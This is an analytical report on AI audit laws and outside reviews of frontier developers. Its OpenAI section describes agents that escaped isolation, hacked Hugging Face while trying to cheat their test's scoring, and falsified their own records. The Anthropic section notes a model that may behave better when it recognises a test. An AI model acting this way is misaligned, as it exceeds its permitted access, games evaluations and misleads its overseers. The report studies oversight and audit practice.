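Newsom signed both California laws on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 requires anyone offering, selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029 to register first with the state's Government Operations Agency. According to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), members of the public can report a registered auditor's misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

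A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor checking whether a developer had followed its SB 53 framework would have to register. A laboratory testing a model's knowledge of virology for the developer's own purposes probably would not have to, and neither would an accountant doing an ordinary SOC 2 examination. A developer that wanted one audit to cover both California and Illinois would need a registered auditor.

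The independence rules are more detailed than those of Illinois. According to Mondaq, a registered auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not assign anyone to the audit who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. Lawmakers weakened this rule, and the final version only stops auditors from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the developer later still has a reason to be lenient.

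Each report must state the scope of the audit, its limits, its results and the remedies for any deficiencies. The auditor gives the report to the company and must keep a copy for at least ten years. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules because the state's accountancy board already regulates them. This avoids duplicate rules, but it also means that complaints against these auditors are investigated by a board with far more experience in accounting than in AI.

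Registration identifies an auditor and the procedures it says it follows, but does not show whether the auditor is competent. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for competence. The state may designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if it has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the designating agency must consider the applicant's technical staff, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. An IVO may accept fees from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. It can lose the credential for misrepresentation, poor records or lapses in its own cybersecurity.

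Working groups will help choose the standards, and they must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies know the technology, but they have an interest in standards they can easily meet. An earlier draft included a state commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law has neither. A covered audit concerns only the controls needed for legal compliance, so the state has no standard of its own for whether a developer is safe enough.

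Under SB 813, no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The main reason to do so is the possibility of a lawsuit. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit took place under one of the identified standards "is relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. In a briefing for businesses, Mondaq says this suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but it calls the exact meaning unclear.

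The clause could also hurt the developer. Suppose an audit found in January that an AI agent could make unapproved payments, the developer did nothing, and customers lost money in August. The customers' lawyers would want the audit report. Developers that expect bad findings, which are the ones that most need an audit, might therefore decide it is safer not to commission one.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed them up. The agency must now publish the IVO criteria by May 1, 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. Mondaq gives both May 1 and December 1, 2027 as the deadline for opening the registry. Auditors still don't have to register until 2029. The agency also had to consult national experts and send the governor recommendations by November 16, 2026, on whether it would be feasible and effective to:

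- place IVOs inside frontier developers
- have IVOs verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government has verified
- extend incident reports to cases in which a developer loses control of a model

California would come closest to Illinois if independent verification organizations (IVOs) verified frameworks and risk assessments. The governor can change the agency's timetable by order, but he would presumably need a new statute to make developers accept an audit, since SB 813 expressly does not require one.

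### Should auditors or audits come first?

California is regulating auditors before it requires any audits, while Illinois has required audits before regulating auditors. The argument for California's order is that an audit mandate is of little use without competent auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that experts still find it very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. If all developers have to buy audits when hardly anyone knows how to do them, some will buy bad ones, as some companies did with SOC 2.

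But few firms will train staff for work that nobody has to commission. A fixed date gives accounting firms and model testers a reason to invest, and Illinois has given them almost 18 months from the signing of its law. The audits it requires also mostly cover compliance, which auditors can test with methods they already have. On balance, imposing the requirement first, as Illinois did, seems better for compliance reviews, but a mandate to certify that a model is safe would be premature.

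California's law may also help developers comply with Illinois's. If California publishes its criteria on time, developers will have eight months to find a designated IVO before the Illinois duty begins, and hiring one would be an easy way to show that their auditor is competent.

Virginia may add a third set of rules. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the legislature has told a commission to study how the state could license AI auditors, and that a bill could follow in early 2027. The Coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to the Illinois and California bills, compares AI auditors to accounting firms that put their reputation at risk, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's accounts. The example also shows the limits of that incentive, since the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen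 from approving the accounts.

### Outside tests under the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers tests of models rather than audits of companies. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose "systemic risk", in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.

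The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer little reason to help the field grow. The evaluators' reports go to the European Commission's AI Office with the developer's own safety report, so an official can compare the two, which a customer generally cannot do. An outside evaluation under the code could find a dangerous ability that an Illinois auditor would miss, but the Illinois auditor is more likely to discover that the developer ignored its own release procedure.

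### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems
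2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and problems get fixed
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures repairs

The committee's duty to ensure repairs goes beyond the engrossed Illinois bill, which calls only for recommendations from the auditor. But Trump accurately described the accord as "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". A company that never hired an auditor would break no enforceable rule in the accord, though one that falsely told customers it had passed an outside audit could still face an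 ordinary claim for deception.

There is still a reasonable case for voluntary audits. The companies can begin at once, 15 months before the Illinois duty starts. According to the National Law Review, developers have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, and a rule that prescribes every safeguard could soon be obsolete. A requirement for effective controls and independent tests may last longer. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and their accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. If early audits show which tests work, legislators can write better rules. Voluntary audits can also spread through customer demand, as SOC 2 did.

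The accord is less like SOC 2 than the comparison suggests. SOC 2 had published criteria, licensed auditors and customers who would not sign a contract without a report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the lack of rules on auditors a critical gap, because the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise and truthfully say that an outside evaluator had assessed their controls, even if the assessments differed greatly in quality. One developer might have a firm spend three weeks checking controls it helped design, to see whether alarms about chemical weapons reach someone on duty. The other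 might give evaluators with no ties to it six months with a version of the model that has no safeguards.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from rules that favor accredited firms. Her criticism of the text is still correct, and the National Law Review independently lists mostly the same omissions. The remedies she proposes include minimum qualifications, disclosure of methods and conflicts, and independent quality reviews. She mentions accreditation only "where appropriate", which is fair because no accreditation yet exists for judging whether a frontier model might act against its developer's intentions.

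Another problem is that the accord's third layer has the outside auditor assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A SOC auditor also judges a control's design, and so can object to one that works as intended but is too weak. An evaluator who took the accord literally would have no reason to object to such a control. For example, if a developer intends its monitoring system to scan one conversation in 1,000 for signs of an attack, and the system does so every day, the control operates as intended even though it leaves the other 999 unscanned.

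### What changes for the customer

Once the Illinois audits begin, a bank will be able to download an audit report on every large frontier developer, including those it has not bought from. It will not have to request the report or agree to confidentiality terms, as it would for a SOC 2 report. A small firm that accepted the developer's click-through terms will get the same report. The engrossed text does not say how quickly an auditor must finish, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or even 2029.

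Publication also makes bad audits easier to catch, because anyone will be able to compare an auditor's Illinois reports with one another, which few readers of the Delve reports could do. The auditor must also describe its methods and the information it reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign the results.

The Illinois audit covers few of the bank's own concerns. It deals with catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A payroll leak that costs the bank $5 million, wrong answers about card fees and an unapproved $900 invoice all fall far below that threshold. The audit and the SOC 2 report overlap mainly on how the company is run and who can access the model weights. The bank still needs the SOC 2 report, a test of its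 own agent and, in Europe, the audit rights that EU law requires.

The bank cannot enforce the audit under the act either, because only the attorney general can sue. It keeps its contract remedies, with the same liability caps. It may also have a harder time suing a careless auditor than it would after a SOC 2 report, because the auditor wrote for the public rather than for a limited group of named readers, and courts since *Ultramares* have been wary of claims from so broad an audience.

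The bank can still use the legal duty in negotiations. It could ask the developer to send each report on publication, explain any deviation that affects the bank's service, and let the bank end the contract without penalty if the next report records the same deviation. The developer can't object that an extra audit would be too expensive or would expose other customers' data, because it has to commission the audit anyway.

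A legal duty may most benefit people who are not customers. Under the Illinois act, non-customers can read the report, and the attorney general can sue on the state's behalf without waiting for a customer to complain.

Under the accord alone, the bank still has to ask whether an outside assessment exists, and the developer may still decline to share it. If the developer cites the accord in a sales meeting, the bank should ask who the evaluator was, which controls and model versions it examined, what criteria it used and whether it helped design any of those controls.

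## What outside reviews of frontier developers have shown

Outside researchers have examined parts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety work several times since 2025, although no law required it. They have found weak reasoning in the developers' arguments and have established facts that no customer could have obtained. But the developers largely decided what the reviews covered and could remove confidential material from the published reports.

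### Checking Anthropic's argument about sabotage

In a report dated February 11, 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, which means acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Accountants would find this kind of claim the hardest to attest. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument instead of trying to measure the risk.

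METR assessed the claims in Anthropic's own report, so Anthropic in effect chose which questions the review addressed. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the unredacted text and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR also used its own measurements of the model's abilities. It published its review 29 days after the date of Anthropic's report. METR's standard policy is to take no payment from developers for independent assessments.

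METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion despite finding significant problems in the analysis behind eight of the 15 claims it graded. It was "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 was unable to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. The model might recognize a test and behave better during it, and METR knew of minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. METR also objected that Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees as evidence for the limits of the model's abilities.

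Anthropic also told METR privately that one experiment had methodological flaws and had probably overstated the model's skill at completing a suspicious side task unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic withheld five passages from the public version. METR had read all five and thought publishing them would not have told the public much more about the risk. It also wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Someone reviewing a model before its release would not have that evidence.

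The review plausibly reached AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), and only for sabotage, because METR relied largely on Anthropic's account of its own experiments. A bank that reads the summary may conclude that competent outsiders saw the full argument and accepted it despite several weak points, but it cannot learn from the summary whether its own agent might pay an invoice without approval.

METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered two older models and also agreed with Anthropic. METR (2026) followed in May with a review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of models automating research. In both 2026 reviews, METR assessed a revised text as well as the original and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match. Anthropic's willingness to revise its reports is a good sign, but a customer has to check which version METR's verdict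 covers.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was broader. Four developers each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report. This exercise comes closer to the company-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, because it covers companies rather than single models and METR can repeat it periodically. It still plausibly reached only AAL-1, since METR depended on what the developers chose to share.

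### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic invited METR to study internal data and interview staff, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The work began earlier in the year and covered test scores for unreleased models.

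METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Progress that used to take a year would take about six months at the central estimate, and between four and a little over nine months across the range.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose how far they depended on the redacted evidence. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

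Unlike a customer with a SOC 2 report, a reader of METR's November assessment cannot look up much of the evidence and must trust METR's judgment on the most important points. METR's access may have been close to AAL-2 for this one question, but the public cannot check the work to the same standard. A bank can conclude that the model behind its assistant may soon change more often, and should plan to repeat its own tests more often too.

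Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the assessment, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against that policy.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions about what the agents did, how they cooperated, what they were thinking and whether they concealed their actions.

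OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers expected to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They started with about 285 records of agents' work, and OpenAI provided 1,196 after they pointed out that the data were incomplete. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

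The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined an attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how their test was scored so that they could cheat on it. Some had also experimented with falsifying their own records, and about 7% of the records contained small false entries.

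Three people had six days to analyze about 1,300 records. Reading them all would have meant 72 per person per day, and many were longer than a shelf of books. They therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, which had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no case of the analysis agents lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. It also could not rule out that the attacking agents had altered some of the data before OpenAI copied it.

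OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR reported that, except where it said otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. In a footnote, METR also admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting future investigators had influenced its judgment calls in drafting and editing, though it stood by its findings. The footnote is more candid than anything in a typical SOC report, but it also shows that an unpaid reviewer can feel pressure to please its host.

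According to The Decoder, METR had said beforehand that a full investigation, including the causes of the behavior, could take weeks or months. This review plausibly reached AAL-1. The researchers saw more raw data than that level requires, but they had far less time than AAL-2 requires and studied only one incident.

A bank can rely on the report's broad account of what the agents did during those days. The bank can't conclude that OpenAI has fixed the problem, because METR did not examine the repairs. The report also does not show how common such incidents are. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, called the attack just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

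### Government tests before release

Government institutes have mostly tested models rather than reviewed developers' arguments. In December 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes published the results of a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model, done before its release. The institutes chose their own tests, in cybersecurity, biology and software development, and their governments paid for the work. On the US institute's 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model, a difference of four challenges. The institutes cautioned that their time and resources were limited, and that more of both could have changed their conclusions.

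The arrangement continued with OpenAI's next major reasoning model, o3. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessors, including the two institutes, had received early versions of o3 and the final release candidates. It said it reports assessors' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant". A customer who reads only those documents therefore sees the findings OpenAI selected.

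These tests fall at or below AAL-1 because the testers examine a model only briefly and learn little about how the company makes decisions. From the results, a bank may conclude that a particular version showed a certain level of ability and that its developer let outsiders test it before public release, but the bank cannot treat the results as government approval.

### Evaluators inside the company

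On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. OpenAI's Sam Altman then pledged "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for its assessors, which included time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that managers ignored their own policy.

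Anthropic was the first to give outside evaluators internal access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A customer who hears that Anthropic has "independent evaluators" should ask which tier they are in.

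OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four organizations. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce will have a team there for six weeks from early December.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic may remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture |
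| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the company's monitoring | The work covers less than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees tell it |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behavior | Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
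| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's terms for outside assessors fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though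 the magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but thinks it breaks the September promise. This seems right. The assessors will see training data and unreleased models that earlier outside testers rarely saw, and Transluce may publish a list of the requests that OpenAI refused. But if Transluce finds a dangerous flaw in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, the finding will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and not to the public.

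Apollo's terms use "attestation" to mean OpenAI's formal confirmation of something an employee said, which an accountant would call management's assertion. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so, and such refusals are worth looking for in Apollo's two planned reports.

By late November neither company's embedded evaluators appeared to have published an assessment. McCandlish described METR's November assessment of Anthropic as separate work. If the evaluators get what the announcements describe, METR's work at Anthropic could reach AAL-2, and Apollo's could come close on its four narrow claims. Transluce's six weeks of work and METR's first assessment at OpenAI, which covers a single training run, look more like AAL-1. Goodfire is closer to a consultant than an auditor. Until the reports appear, a bank can conclude only that the companies have given the evaluators access.

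### Three dismissals

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. It said on October 1 that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believes he was actually fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, said he was told that he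 had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI replied on October 9 that a thorough investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers described in their public letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* carries the full statement, in which OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. OpenAI also promised to go ahead with outside assessors and signed the four agreements about five weeks later.

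It is unclear from the public statements who is right, because OpenAI has not described the information or how the researchers allegedly mishandled it. Both accounts may be partly true, since a company can have a genuine confidentiality complaint that arises from contact with an evaluator. But other employees now have a reason to say less to outsiders unless the rules on what they may share are very clear.

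Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. OpenAI has a list of approved employees for Apollo's assessment. If anyone else approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The list protects approved employees, who know they may speak, but not an unlisted employee who wants to report a problem without the company's knowledge.

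### Money, staff and access

METR is no longer short of money. In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. If an AAL-3 audit costs $5 million a year, which is within Brundage and colleagues' estimate of "several million", auditing all six companies that signed the White House Accord would cost $30 million a year. The new commitments would cover that for more than two years if METR spent them on nothing else.

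Computing could cost more than staff. The Hugging Face investigation used about $67,000 of credits per day on site. At that rate, a four-month assessment with 80 working days would need $5.3 million in credits. Evaluators who accept free computing from developers avoid that expense, but they could not easily continue if a developer withdrew it.

Qualified auditors are harder to find than funding. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Six people cannot cover every role at a frontier developer. METR must also split its limited staff between two companies, since it now has a team at Anthropic and has agreed to assess OpenAI. If METR has a blind spot, it will probably affect the reports on both companies.

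METR has also become a target for attackers. It disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which outsiders stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. A developer can reasonably cite such incidents when it insists that evaluators work on the developer's machines.

Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the evaluator still needs the developer to grant it access again. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's auditor laws, said evaluators had told her they "have to be careful" for this reason. Goodfire may have an additional conflict because it could receive another acquisition offer. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

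Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have also signed a letter asking developers to give several evaluation groups full editorial control and the same access as their own safety staff. A pool could pay for computing as well as salaries, but it would not give evaluators access, because each developer could still refuse any group whose last report it disliked.
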